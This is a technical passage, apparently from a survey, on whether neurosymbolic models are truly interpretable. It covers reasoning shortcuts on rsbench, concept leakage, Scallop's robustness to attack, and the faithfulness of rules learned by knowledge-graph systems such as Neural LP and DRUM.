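Theory can show that shortcuts are possible, but not how often models learn them in training. Researchers can measure this on rsbench, a collection of tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024 with a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts in a task. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) used three rsbench tasks to test a remedy that needs very few concept labels.

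MNIST-EvenOdd is a digit-addition task that uses only some pairs of digits. DeepProbLog named only 8% of the digits correctly, slightly worse than the 10% expected from random guessing. A network can misread digits and still get every sum right. If the only training pairs were 0 + 6 and 2 + 8, for example, it could read both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5. DeepProbLog merged digits in this way and left about two-thirds of the available symbols unused.

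Andolfi and Giunchiglia's remedy ties each concept to a few labelled examples. The network turns each image into a vector, and the average vector of the labelled examples for a concept becomes its prototype. For a new image at distance d from each prototype, the probability of concept c is

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d_c^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d_{c'}^2}}$$

If the squared distance from an image's vector is 1 to the prototype for "4", 3 to the one for "9" and much larger to the others, "4" gets a probability of 0.88. Training still adjusts the network to satisfy the rule and the known sums. But to classify a 4 as "9", the network now has to move the image's vector away from that of the labelled 4 it resembles.

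The table compares remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd by their concept F1 score. The columns are three ways of combining a network with the rule.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Reconstructing the image | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Spreading predictions over all concepts | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Labelling every 4 and 9 | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Spreading predictions and labelling 4s and 9s | 96% | 31% | 98% |
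| All three of these | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| Pretraining on one labelled image per digit | 55% | 42% | 39% |
| Prototypes with one labelled image per digit | 96% | 98% | 95% |

The pretrained networks also had more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images but still did much worse than the prototypes. So ten labels helped far more when the method used them as anchors throughout training. For two of the three systems, spreading the predictions and labelling all the 4s and 9s worked just as well, but needed many more labels.

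Prototypes were less important on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes. With nine labelled examples, they raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 25% to 94%, but pretraining on the same examples and their altered copies reached 91%, so nearly all of the gain came from having labels. The score with prototypes fell to 65% when one concept had no labelled example and to 42% when two had none. Prototypes also improved the final answers on this task. Shortcuts by definition leave the answers right, so they don't fully explain the original network's poor concepts.

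The driving task, BDD-OIA, is much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 street scenes with 21 concepts each, and concept F1 rose from 8% to only 16%, with a spread of about 15 points between runs. The network merged far fewer concepts than before but still got most of them wrong. The paper's guarantee about shortcuts assumes that images of the same concept cluster around its prototype. That is plausible for handwritten digits but less so for street scenes, where a pedestrian can take up a tiny part of the image and look different each time.

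### What the remedies cost

Labelling concepts directly is the most obvious remedy, but it can also take the most work, because a flexible network might learn the right concepts for the combinations in the labelled images and the wrong ones for other combinations. In the worst case, someone would have to label every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have more than two million. A network that reads each object separately needs fewer labels, because a label for a digit in one pair applies to the same digit in every pair. Marconato and colleagues also mention using large pretrained models to produce the labels, but these models make mistakes even on basic concepts.

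Multi-task training asks the network to answer several questions with the same concepts. It needs no concept labels, but someone has to choose extra questions that separate the concepts and supply the answers. In the earlier example with the training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, also asking whether the first digit is larger rules out some shortcuts, but a network could still answer everything correctly while reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

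Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product as well as the sum and say that this leaves only the correct reading. But in these two examples, the network could still swap 4 and 5, because sum and product determine which two digits are in a pair but not their order. Asking all three questions would settle which reading is correct. In a driving system, the extra question, such as what an ambulance should do, would need different answers for pedestrians and red lights.

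BEARS, a method that Marconato and others published in 2024, is meant to alert users to shortcuts without removing them. It trains several concept networks, usually five to ten, to give the right answers while differing as much as possible in the concepts they identify. One network might label every pedestrian as a red light, and another every red light as a pedestrian. For an image with only a pedestrian, averaging these two networks' outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5. If all the networks identify green lights the same way, that concept keeps a high probability and the user has more reason to trust it.

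A single ordinary network can't easily represent this uncertainty. For a 1 followed by a 0 in the XOR task, it should assign a probability of 0.5 to (1,0) and 0.5 to the swapped reading (0,1). But most systems treat the symbols as independent, so if each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, (0,0) and (1,1) also get a probability of 0.25 each, and both give the wrong answer. BEARS avoids this by averaging the probabilities that several networks, each confident, assign to whole combinations of symbols.

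BEARS needs no concept labels, but it multiplies the computation needed for training, and users still don't know what an uncertain concept means. Its uncertainty estimates are probably most useful for deciding which concepts to label. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing this way worked better than using the uncertainty of a single network, which tends to be very confident even about concepts it has learned badly.

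### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models predict concepts and then compute the answer from them. They are usually trained with concept labels, which make it much harder for "red light" to come to mean "pedestrian". However, the second stage is often a network that learns its own rule, which allows other faults.

One problem is leakage, where the scores carry information beyond what the concepts' names describe. Suppose two plant species have the same leaf shape, texture and toothed margin, so the named concepts can't distinguish them. The first network could still score "toothed" at 0.80 for one species and 0.95 for the other, and the second stage could learn to tell them apart by whether the score is above 0.90. A test of the concepts would find no errors, because both species have toothed leaves and both scores are above 0.5. The user would see "toothed" in both explanations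 and not know why the answers differ.

Researchers can test for leakage by rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses them. In this example, accuracy on an equal mix of the two species would fall from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A drop after rounding isn't always a sign of leakage, because scores that reflect real uncertainty about a blurred leaf can also help the second stage. Using a fixed rule for the second stage leaves less room for leakage because the rule can't learn a cut-off at 0.90.

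If nobody labels the concepts and the second stage also learns its rule, errors in the two stages can cancel out. The first network could output "red light" only when there is none, and the second stage could learn to stop when "red light" is absent, so the system would still stop at red lights. Takemura and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bortolotti and colleagues on such joint reasoning shortcuts. Some newer bottleneck models get their concepts from pretrained vision-language models instead of human labels. According to Marra and colleagues, this saves work but can bring in the pretrained model's errors about what the concepts mean.

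### Symbols under attack

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory team that ranked neurosymbolic systems as interpretable by definition also tested them in other ways. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary networks with models written in Scallop, a logic programming language that can be part of a network's training. For each task, both models processed the input with similar networks, but the ordinary model had a learned final stage where the other had a Scallop program. To save computation, Scallop considers only the k most likely derivations of each answer, and the team tried several values of k.

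The researchers counted a system as more interpretable if it had an intermediate representation and a trace of how it reached the answer. Every Scallop model met this definition before the experiments began, whereas accuracy, confidence, performance on corrupted inputs and resistance to attack were measured. In the main attack, an adversary with full knowledge of the model makes small changes to the input to cause errors. Attack success is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys, so lower is better. The ranges cover the different values of k.

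| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, Scallop | Attack success, neural | Attack success, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding five digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% |
| Counting 3s and 4s in five images | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Identifying leaves | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
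| Recognising spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |
| Tracing paths (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |

Scallop helped most when the program supplied arithmetic or counting that the ordinary network would otherwise have had to learn. With 5% of the training data, it got 91.7% of three-digit sums right, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary network. It also lost less accuracy on distorted digits. But on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data, the ordinary network did better, scoring 41.1% compared with Scallop's 30.1%.

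The results for confidence were mixed, and Scallop's largest errors in confidence were usually worse than the ordinary network's. For spoken words, the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers ranged from 2.6 to 11.2 points depending on k, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary network. Changing k after training made little difference on most of the tasks where the team tried it.

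The CIFAR-10 program shows another way a symbol's meaning can differ from its label. It identifies classes from 11 concepts such as "has wings", and its table lists aeroplanes as having wheels. Training therefore pushes the network to predict wheels even when a photograph shows a plane in flight with its wheels retracted. The concept means "belongs to a class of things that have wheels", and a user who looked for wheels in the picture could reasonably think the network had made a mistake.

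A much clearer failure occurred on Pathfinder, a task that involves deciding whether a path connects two dots. The network estimates which of 1,024 pixels contain dots and which neighbouring pixels are connected, and the program uses these estimates to work out whether there is a path. When Richards and colleagues plotted the estimates over the images, they found the same small circuit in the same place every time. The network was deciding the answer itself and switching a single dot on or off to make the program output it.

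The ordinary network was about as accurate, but attacks destroyed nearly all of the Scallop models' accuracy. Richards and colleagues take this as evidence that shortcuts and vulnerability to attack are closely related. This is plausible, since an attacker would have to switch only one dot. But the evidence for the link comes from one task, and Scallop models were also more vulnerable on leaves and spoken words, where the paper reports no shortcuts, so some other feature of the models could have contributed in all three cases. A better test would compare two Scallop models of the same design on Pathfinder, one trained with labels for the real dots and paths and the other without.

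### Can people catch a visible shortcut?

Richards and colleagues count it as an advantage that they could find the Pathfinder shortcut. An ordinary network with the same accuracy might rely on an equally bad shortcut, but it has no dots and paths that researchers could plot to find it. Someone choosing between models by accuracy alone would have picked the Scallop model without knowing about the problem. This is a good argument for keeping the symbols, although it gives much more reason to inspect a trace than to trust it.

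Finding a shortcut also depends on somebody checking for it. The researchers who introduced Scallop had used the same task in 2021 without checking whether the dots and paths matched the images. The Pathfinder shortcut was unusually easy to recognise because the circuit was in the same place in every picture. If a detector reports pedestrians as red lights, the error is visible only when there is a pedestrian and no red light. If one image in 50 is like this, a person who checks 20 randomly chosen traces has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none.

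Choosing the images deliberately would work better. A tester who suspects this confusion can collect pictures of pedestrians crossing at green lights and check a handful of traces. Researchers who don't suspect a specific confusion can train several networks on the same answers and compare their concepts, as BEARS does. Disagreement reveals a problem, but the networks may also agree because they all found the same shortcut.

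## How rules and paths complete a knowledge base

The networks in the earlier examples had to learn symbols like "5" or "pedestrian" from images. A knowledge graph already consists of named entities and relations, so its symbols are much less likely to take on unintended meanings. But a system can still predict using numbers derived from those symbols, and the rules it shows may then account for only a small part of its predictions.

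### One missing triple

Each triple in a knowledge graph has a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (Schramm, Wehner and Schmid, 2024) uses the example of a car manufacturer's graph in which Klara works at BMW. Suppose the graph also has the triple (BMW, located in, Munich), but (Klara, works in, Munich) is missing. In knowledge base completion, a system receives the question (Klara, works in, ?), scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer and returns a ranked list, ideally with Munich first.

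Embedding models do this by turning every entity and relation into a vector. TransE, an influential model from 2013, treats a relation as a movement from the head to the tail:

$$\text{score}(h, r, t) = -\lVert h + r - t \rVert$$

Suppose training has placed Klara at (2, 1) and given "works in" the vector (3, 2). Their sum is (5, 3). If Munich is at (5, 4) and Stuttgart at (8, 7), their distances from that point are 1 and 5, so Munich ranks higher. A user who asks why gets only the two distances. The triple about Klara's employer probably helped determine her vector, but so did every other triple that mentions her, and training combined their effects in the same two numbers.

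Researchers can look for the reason for a prediction after the model makes it, by removing facts and checking whether the score changes. *KGExplainer* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes the entities around a prediction one at a time, retrains the nearby vectors and keeps the entities that matter most, as long as they form a connected piece of the graph. To check this piece, it trains a separate network to imitate the embedding model and gives it only that piece. If the imitation still makes the prediction, the explanation scores well. This tests fidelity only indirectly, because the imitation may rely on different facts from the original model.

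### Rules with a count behind them

A Horn rule has one conclusion and a conjunction of conditions. The rule that would recover Klara's missing triple is

$$\text{works\_at}(x, z) \wedge \text{located\_in}(z, y) \Rightarrow \text{works\_in}(x, y)$$

The conditions are the rule's body and the conclusion is its head. Rule miners such as AMIE search the graph for rules like this and count how often they hold. Suppose the graph has five people whose employer's city it knows:

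| Person | City of employer | Recorded city of work |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Munich | Munich |
| Ben | Munich | Munich |
| Carla | Stuttgart | Stuttgart |
| David | Stuttgart | Berlin |
| Klara | Munich | none |

The standard confidence of a rule is the share of its predictions that are already in the graph, here 3/5 or 0.6. It counts Klara against the rule, although her missing city of work is the kind of gap the rule is meant to fill. AMIE therefore has a second measure, which leaves out people with no recorded city of work and gives 3/4, or 0.75. This measure treats any recorded cities of work as a person's complete list, so David still counts as an error even if he works in both Berlin and Stuttgart. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) scores rules by a ratio similar to the standard one and notes that a rule with a score below 1 may be correct,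 because the graph is incomplete.

AMIE builds rules by adding one condition at a time and drops any rule that too few facts support. AnyBURL, a miner from 2019, samples paths from the graph and generalises them by replacing entities with variables. It could turn the path Anna – works at – BMW – located in – Munich into the rule above, or into a narrower one that applies only to BMW employees. AnyBURL can stop at any time and return the best rules found so far.

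When several rules suggest answers, AnyBURL ranks each answer by its most confident rule and uses the next most confident rule only to break ties. If a rule with confidence 0.6 suggests Munich and another with 0.5 suggests Augsburg, where Klara lives, Munich ranks first. The user can see which rule put it there and look up the people the 0.6 is based on. This is a much better reason than a distance between vectors, though it still describes a pattern in the graph rather than Klara's actual working arrangements.

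### Agents that walk through the graph

MINERVA, a system from 2018, finds a path for each question without first compiling a list of rules. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent starts at Klara. At each step, a neural network uses the question and the path so far to assign a probability to every link leading out of the current entity, and the agent follows one of these links. After a fixed number of steps, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it has reached the right answer and 0 otherwise.

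If the agent goes from Klara to BMW to Munich, the user can read that path as the reason for the answer. The agent did take this path, but the network that chose it works with learned vectors, so the user can't see why it chose "works at" over Klara's other links. The reward also depends only on where the agent ends up, so a path from Klara to her sister to Munich gets the same reward as the path through BMW if her sister also works in Munich. A confidence score would show how unreliable the route through a sister is for other people, but a single path doesn't have one.

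Incomplete graphs also cause trouble in training, because MINERVA gives the agent no reward for reaching a correct answer that is missing from the graph. MultiHop, another system from 2018, uses a pretrained embedding model to estimate how plausible such an answer is and gives a partial reward. It also hides some links at random during training so that the agent tries other routes. The user still gets a readable path, but an opaque model has helped determine which paths the agent learned to take.

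Some conclusions need more than one path to support them. In an example by Ma and colleagues, a system predicts that the online retailers Alibaba and JD.com are competitors because both invest in retail. Two companies could invest in retail in different countries without competing. The prediction is much better supported if we add that both are in China, but this is a separate connection between the companies, and a single path can't include both connections.

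### Learning rules by multiplying matrices

AMIE and AnyBURL score rules by a fixed formula. In *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017) wanted to learn the rules and their weights together, by the same gradual adjustment that trains a neural network. Their system, Neural LP, represents each relation k as a matrix Mₖ with a row and a column for every entity. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the graph has the triple (i, k, j), and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrix for "works at" by the one for "located in" gives a matrix whose entry for Klara and Munich is the number of two-step paths from Klara to Munich through those relations.

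With T steps, the core of the scoring formula is

$$\text{score}(x, y) = v_x^{\top} \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} a_{t,k} M_k \right) v_y$$

The vectors on either side pick out the row for x and the column for y. The weight a with subscripts t and k sets how much the system uses relation k at step t, and each relation to be predicted has its own weights. The full system also lets a step use the results of any earlier step, so it can learn rules shorter than T.

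A graph with 237 relations has 237² = 56,169 possible two-step rules for each conclusion, but this design needs only 2 × 237 = 474 weights. Yang and colleagues recover a rule by multiplying the weights of its relations.

The saving has a cost, because the system can't set the weight of each rule separately. Suppose it should learn two rules for "uncle of". Let A stand for "brother of", B for "parent of", C for "husband of" and D for "aunt of". A parent's brother is an uncle (A then B), and so is an aunt's husband (C then D). To use both rules, the system puts weight 0.5 on A and C at step one, and 0.5 on B and D at step two. Multiplying out gives

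$$(0.5A + 0.5C)(0.5B + 0.5D) = 0.25AB + 0.25AD + 0.25CB + 0.25CD$$

The system has also learned two unintended rules. Under "C then B", the husband of someone's parent is their uncle, though he is usually their father. Under "A then D", an aunt's brother is an uncle, which is often right, but he may also be the father. Both rules have the same weight as the intended ones, so nothing in the extracted list marks them as unintended.

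The problem remains whatever the weights are, because the weight of AB times the weight of CD always equals the weight of AD times the weight of CB. If both intended rules have nonzero weight, so do both unintended ones. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *DRUM*. For two three-step rules with no relation in common, at least two other rules must each have a weight no lower than that of the lower-weighted rule in the pair. In Neural LP, the result applies to rules of the maximum length.

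In practice, two of Neural LP's three highest-ranked rules for "son" on a dataset of family relationships were wrong, including one that makes a person's brother their son. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) describes this as a tendency to learn meaningless rules with high confidence because they share a condition with valid ones.

DRUM, the system that Sadeghian and colleagues propose, adds up L separate products:

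$$\text{score}(x, y) = v_x^{\top} \left( \sum_{j=1}^{L} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} a_{j,t,k} M_k \right) v_y$$

With two products (L = 2), one can put all its weight on A followed by B, and the other on C followed by D. The sum is AB + CD, so the unintended rules get zero weight. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that DRUM can represent any set of rules exactly if L is large enough. Their proof uses one product for each rule, but their experiments use at most three or four. DRUM could therefore still give weight to some unintended rules when a relation has ten good ones.

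They tested the change by comparing a one-product version of DRUM with a four-product version, both allowing rules of up to three steps. They measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average score when a correct answer earns 1 point for being ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Using four products raised MRR from 0.91 to 0.95 on family relationships, from 0.77 to 0.80 on medical concepts and from 0.57 to 0.61 on kinship in an Australian Aboriginal community. Two annotators also compared DRUM's rule lists with Neural LP's, and the first mistake came later in DRUM's list for two of the three relations they checked.

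The confidence these systems print next to a rule is easy to misread. Yang and colleagues divide each rule's weight by the highest weight for the same conclusion, so the top rule always gets 1.00. In one of their examples, the top rule predicts that a person married in every place in their country of nationality, so most of its predictions must be wrong. In AMIE, by contrast, a confidence of 1.00 would mean that the graph contained all of the rule's predictions.

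### Whether the rules account for the predictions

Sadeghian and colleagues call Neural LP and DRUM fully interpretable because they make predictions "solely based on the logical rules". Schramm and colleagues go as far as to include faithfulness in their definition of interpretable machine learning. A group at the University of Oxford tested whether the rules that Neural LP prints really match its predictions. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022), compare the trained model M with the extracted rules R, which are written in Datalog, a language for if-then rules. For a set of facts D, let M(D) be the facts that the model predicts and R(D) the facts that follow from applying the rules once. The rules are

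$$\text{sound if } R(D) \subseteq M(D) \text{ for every } D, \qquad \text{complete if } M(D) \subseteq R(D) \text{ for every } D$$

They call rules that are both sound and complete "faithful." This amounts to perfect fidelity on every possible graph, so it concerns the outputs, not the computation behind them.

*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same university, uses a medical example to show why both conditions matter. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. A model predicts that Alice has flu. The rule "a patient has any disease that one of their symptoms indicates" would explain this, but it is unsound because it also implies that Alice has tuberculosis, which the model didn't predict. An incomplete set of rules might contain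 no rule that implies flu, so a doctor who consulted it would find no reason for the prediction. A rule that requires both a matching symptom and contact with a patient who has the disease implies only flu.

Soundness is easy to arrange for Neural LP. The model predicts a fact when the fact's score is above a threshold, and the extraction procedure keeps rules whose weights are above a second threshold. If the second threshold is at least as high as the first, every extracted rule is strong enough to produce a prediction by itself.

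Completeness is impossible for some Neural LP models because Neural LP adds a rule's weight once for each path that matches it. Suppose a rule has weight 0.5 and the prediction threshold is 0.75. One matching path gives a score of 0.5, which is too low, but two different paths give 1.0, so the model predicts the fact. A Datalog rule applies after one match and can't be made to require a second. Tena Cucala and colleagues use a case like this to prove that some Neural LP models have no equivalent set of Datalog rules.

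They also trained Neural LP on 12 benchmarks, extracted rules at the threshold that guarantees soundness, and measured what share of the predicted facts the rules could derive. On benchmarks drawn from Freebase and NELL, two collections of general facts, the share was often below 3%. On those drawn from WordNet, a dictionary in graph form, it was typically between 5% and 30%.

Few rules can pass the threshold alone, partly because a rule's weight is a product of many small numbers. With up to three steps, the product has seven factors, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. Many weak rules and repeated matches can still pass the threshold together.

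Wang and colleagues found the same problem in DRUM, which also counts paths. DRUM's extra products keep some wrong rules out of the extracted list, but the listed rules derived less than 7% of the model's predictions, leaving most of them unexplained. The claim that these systems are fully interpretable was inferred from their design, and the measurements contradict it.

### What it costs to make the rules exact

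As a remedy, Tena Cucala and colleagues propose replacing every sum in Neural LP's calculation with a maximum. A fact's score then comes from its single best rule, much as in AnyBURL, and extra paths don't increase it. They prove that the original extraction procedure gives sound and complete rules for this version if both thresholds are the same. The extracted rules also come close to describing the computation, since the model makes each prediction by applying one of them.

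On the 12 benchmarks, the new version performed about as well as ordinary Neural LP, but its best threshold was typically around 0.00001. The weights of all the rules for one relation add up to 1, so as many as 100,000 rules could in principle pass that threshold. A user could still look up the best rule for a particular prediction, but the complete list might be far too long to read.

For DRUM, Wang and colleagues first extended the language of the rules instead of restricting the model. Suppose a model predicts flu only for people who have been in contact with at least two flu patients. The extended rule is

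$$\text{contact}(x, z_1) \wedge \text{has}(z_1, y) \wedge \text{contact}(x, z_2) \wedge \text{has}(z_2, y) \wedge z_1 \neq z_2 \Rightarrow \text{has}(x, y)$$

The rule counts people by requiring z₁ and z₂ to be different. Rules like this can describe any DRUM model exactly, but the number of combinations to check grows so quickly that extracting them is usually impractical. Wang and colleagues offer a faster method for a single fixed graph. It produces a rule for every prediction the model makes on that graph, and took less than three minutes on each benchmark. If the graph changes, the rules remain sound but may no longer cover every prediction.

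They also tried two restricted versions of DRUM. SMDRUM doesn't count paths but still adds up the scores of its separate products. MMDRUM doesn't count paths either, and it takes the maximum of those scores instead of adding them, so its exact rules are simple chains that are quick to extract. The table gives F1 scores for predicting missing facts, averaged over the four benchmarks from each source, except for family, which has only one dataset.

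| Facts from | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM | Neural LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 50.8 |
| NELL | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 57.5 |
| WordNet | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| Family relationships | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 93.8 |

The effect of exact rules on the score depends heavily on the data. MMDRUM scored about one point lower than DRUM on Freebase, but higher on family relationships. Nearly all of its loss on NELL came from one small benchmark, where it scored 31.9 and DRUM scored 85.4. On WordNet, MMDRUM scored lower in all four benchmarks, by ten points on average. It found slightly more of the missing facts there than DRUM did, but many more of its predictions were wrong. In one of the four, all of DRUM's predictions were correct, compared with 57% of MMDRUM's. Requiring several paths to agree probably filters out many bad predictions, and MMDRUM can't do that.

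MMDRUM also can't combine two separate connections between the same entities. For example, it can't express the rule that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there, just as a single path couldn't show that two competitors both invest in retail and are both in China. SMDRUM can express such rules, but Wang and colleagues judged many of those it learned from the family data irrelevant and saw them as a sign of overfitting. They also concede that rules with so many conditions may be hard to interpret.

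*Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of exact rules to graph neural networks. These networks give each entity a vector, and every layer updates that vector using those of the entity's neighbours. Normally nobody can restate the result as rules, but the paper introduces a restricted class, monotonic graph neural networks, whose predictions can all be explained as Datalog inferences. "Monotonic" means that adding facts to the graph never removes a prediction. Plain Datalog has this property, so any network that matches a Datalog program must have it too.

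*Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* reports that these networks can be trained effectively, but monotonicity limits what they can learn. For example, they can't learn the rule "people work in their employer's city unless the graph lists them as remote workers." Under that rule, adding the fact that Klara works remotely would remove the prediction that she works in Munich, but in a monotonic network, adding facts can't remove predictions.

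### Accuracy compared with embedding models

Sadeghian and colleagues compared DRUM with embedding models and path-walking agents on two standard benchmarks, FB15K-237 from Freebase and WN18RR from WordNet. These are some of the MRR scores:

| System | What the user sees | FB15K-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | score only | 0.358 | 0.470 |
| RotatE | score only | 0.338 | 0.476 |
| MINERVA | path | 0.293 | 0.448 |
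| MultiHop | path | 0.393 | 0.472 |
| Neural LP | rules | 0.240 | 0.435 |
| DRUM, up to two steps | rules | 0.250 | 0.435 |
| DRUM, up to three steps | rules | 0.343 | 0.486 |

By these figures, a system with readable rules or paths could match the best embedding models of 2019. DRUM had the highest MRR of all the systems compared on WN18RR. Its advantage over Neural LP came almost entirely from longer rules, since the two scored nearly the same when DRUM's rules had at most two steps. On smaller datasets, embedding models scored much higher. One of them, ConvE, scored 0.94 on medical concepts and 0.83 on kinship, compared with 0.81 and 0.61 for DRUM.

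Rules have a clear advantage when new entities are added to the graph. The rule about employers and cities applies to a new employee immediately, whereas TransE has no useful vector for a person who wasn't in its training data. When Yang and colleagues tested on entities that were absent from training, TransE put the right answer in its top ten for about 0.5% of questions on a version of Freebase with 237 relations. Neural LP did so for 28%. On an older WordNet benchmark, the figures were 0.01% and 94%, but many relations there have an exact inverse, so a one-step rule is often enough.

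In more recent work, Ma and colleagues describe rule-based methods as limited in accuracy and in how well they scale to complex graphs, and *RAW-Explainer* (2025) states that graph neural networks now outperform both rule-based and embedding methods. RAW-Explainer generates explanations for graph neural networks that have already been trained. A user who wants the most accurate predictions is therefore likely to get explanations from a separate tool, and these may not reflect how the network reached its predictions. The monotonic networks avoid this problem but are less flexible than ordinary ones.

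Language models can find rules without searching the graph, because the names of relations are ordinary words. Given "works at", "located in" and "works in", a language model can propose the rule about Klara, and a program can then compute the rule's confidence by counting. As long as only rules scored this way determine the ranking, a user can check the reason for an answer just as with AMIE. If the language model also ranks the answers, it may draw on its training text for where a well-known person works, and the displayed rule may not have affected the result.

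## Whether rules and paths are reasonable explanations

A rule or path can lead to the right answer and still be a poor reason for believing it. In *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021) labelled paths from path-walking models by hand and found that more than 60% were unreasonable. They also built BIMR, a benchmark that uses human judgments to score how reasonable a system's paths are.

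In one of their examples, a model had to predict the American actor Chuck Connors's manner of death and correctly chose "natural causes". Its path went through Los Angeles and the places where people were born and died, which have nothing to do with how Connors died. It worked because many people in the graph were born or died in Los Angeles, and most deaths are natural. If 80% of the people with a recorded manner of death died naturally, a path from Connors to a random person in that group would reach the right answer 80% of the time. An agent rewarded for right answers will learn to take such paths.

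### How BIMR rates a path

Lv and colleagues first built a knowledge graph, WD15K, with 15,817 entities, 182 relations and 176,524 triples. Most of the entities come from FB15K-237, but the relations come from Wikidata, where their names are easier to read. They set aside 5% of the triples for testing. For each test triple, they searched the training data for every path of up to three steps between the two entities, and found about 16 million paths in total.

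There were too many paths to rate, so the researchers removed the entities from each path and kept only the sequence of relations, which left 96,019 rules. They used the rule miner AnyBURL to select the 15,458 rules with a confidence of at least 0.01, which cover 14.8 million of the paths. For each rule, they sampled up to ten real paths, 102,694 in total. Annotators rated every sampled path as reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). Labelling was less accurate with two or four options.

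A rule's score is the average score of its sampled paths, and every other path that follows the rule gets that same score. For example, the rule that a film's cast includes its producer's spouse scored 0, although it is true of at least three films in the graph. One rule that scored well is that musicians play the instrument used in their occupation, so a guitarist plays the guitar.

BIMR then measures three things. Path recall (PR) is the share of test triples for which a system finds at least one path to the correct answer. Local interpretability (LI) is the average score of the system's best path for those triples. Global interpretability (GI) is the product of the two. If a system finds paths for m of n test triples and S(pᵢ) is the score of the best path for triple i, then

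$$\text{GI} = \text{PR} \times \text{LI} = \frac{m}{n} \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} S(p_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} S(p_i)$$

so a triple without a path counts as 0. The table gives results for some of the systems, multiplied by 100. For MultiHop and RuleGuider, it shows the version with the highest GI. The last column comes from a separate check in which people rated each system's own paths.

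| System | Path recall | Local | Global | Global, rated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| AMIE+ | 77.0 | 42.1 | 32.4 | 26.5 |
| AnyBURL | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| MINERVA | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 | 25.3 |
| MultiHop | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 | 29.1 |
| RuleGuider | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| Best available path | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 | – |

Neural LP finds the most reasonable paths, but it rarely finds any. It finds paths for 102 of 1,000 triples, with an average score of 0.804, for a total of 82 points. AnyBURL finds paths for 989 triples and its total is 380 points, although its average path scores much lower.

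Neural LP also ranked the right answer in its top ten for 30.6% of the questions, three times the share for which its rules gave a path, so at least two-thirds of those answers had no path to explain them. This agrees with Tena Cucala and colleagues' finding that Neural LP's extracted rules account for only a small part of its predictions.

The best path-walking system was RuleGuider, a version of MultiHop that gets an extra reward for following AnyBURL's more confident rules. It scored 30.6, which is 51.7% below the 63.4 that a system would get by always choosing the highest-rated path in the graph. Even that system would fall well short of 100, because the graph contains no good reason for many of its facts. Rules for predicting a cause of death, such as the rule that people die of the same cause as their spouse, did especially badly.

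### What the annotators could judge

The annotators judged whether a path was plausible, not whether it was faithful to how the system reached its answer. The path from a musician through "guitarist" to "guitar" would get the same score whether AnyBURL had used it to rank the answer or a separate tool had attached it to an embedding model's prediction.

A path with a low score can still be useful to the reader. Anyone who sees the path through Los Angeles can tell that the model had no information about how Connors died, and can look for a better source before adding the fact to the graph. The same weak prediction would be harder to spot if an embedding model gave only a score. BIMR measures how good the reasons are, but not how easily a person can recognize bad ones. It also leaves out paths to wrong answers, where a reader most needs to notice a bad reason.

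The ratings contain some noise. The path from Sheryl Crow through "guitarist" to "guitar" scored 1, while the same path from Carly Simon scored 0.5. Averaging several paths for each rule reduces this noise but also hides real differences between paths. For example, "People work in the city where their employer is located" is a good reason when the employer is a bakery with one shop, but a poor one when the employer is a company with offices in 40 countries.

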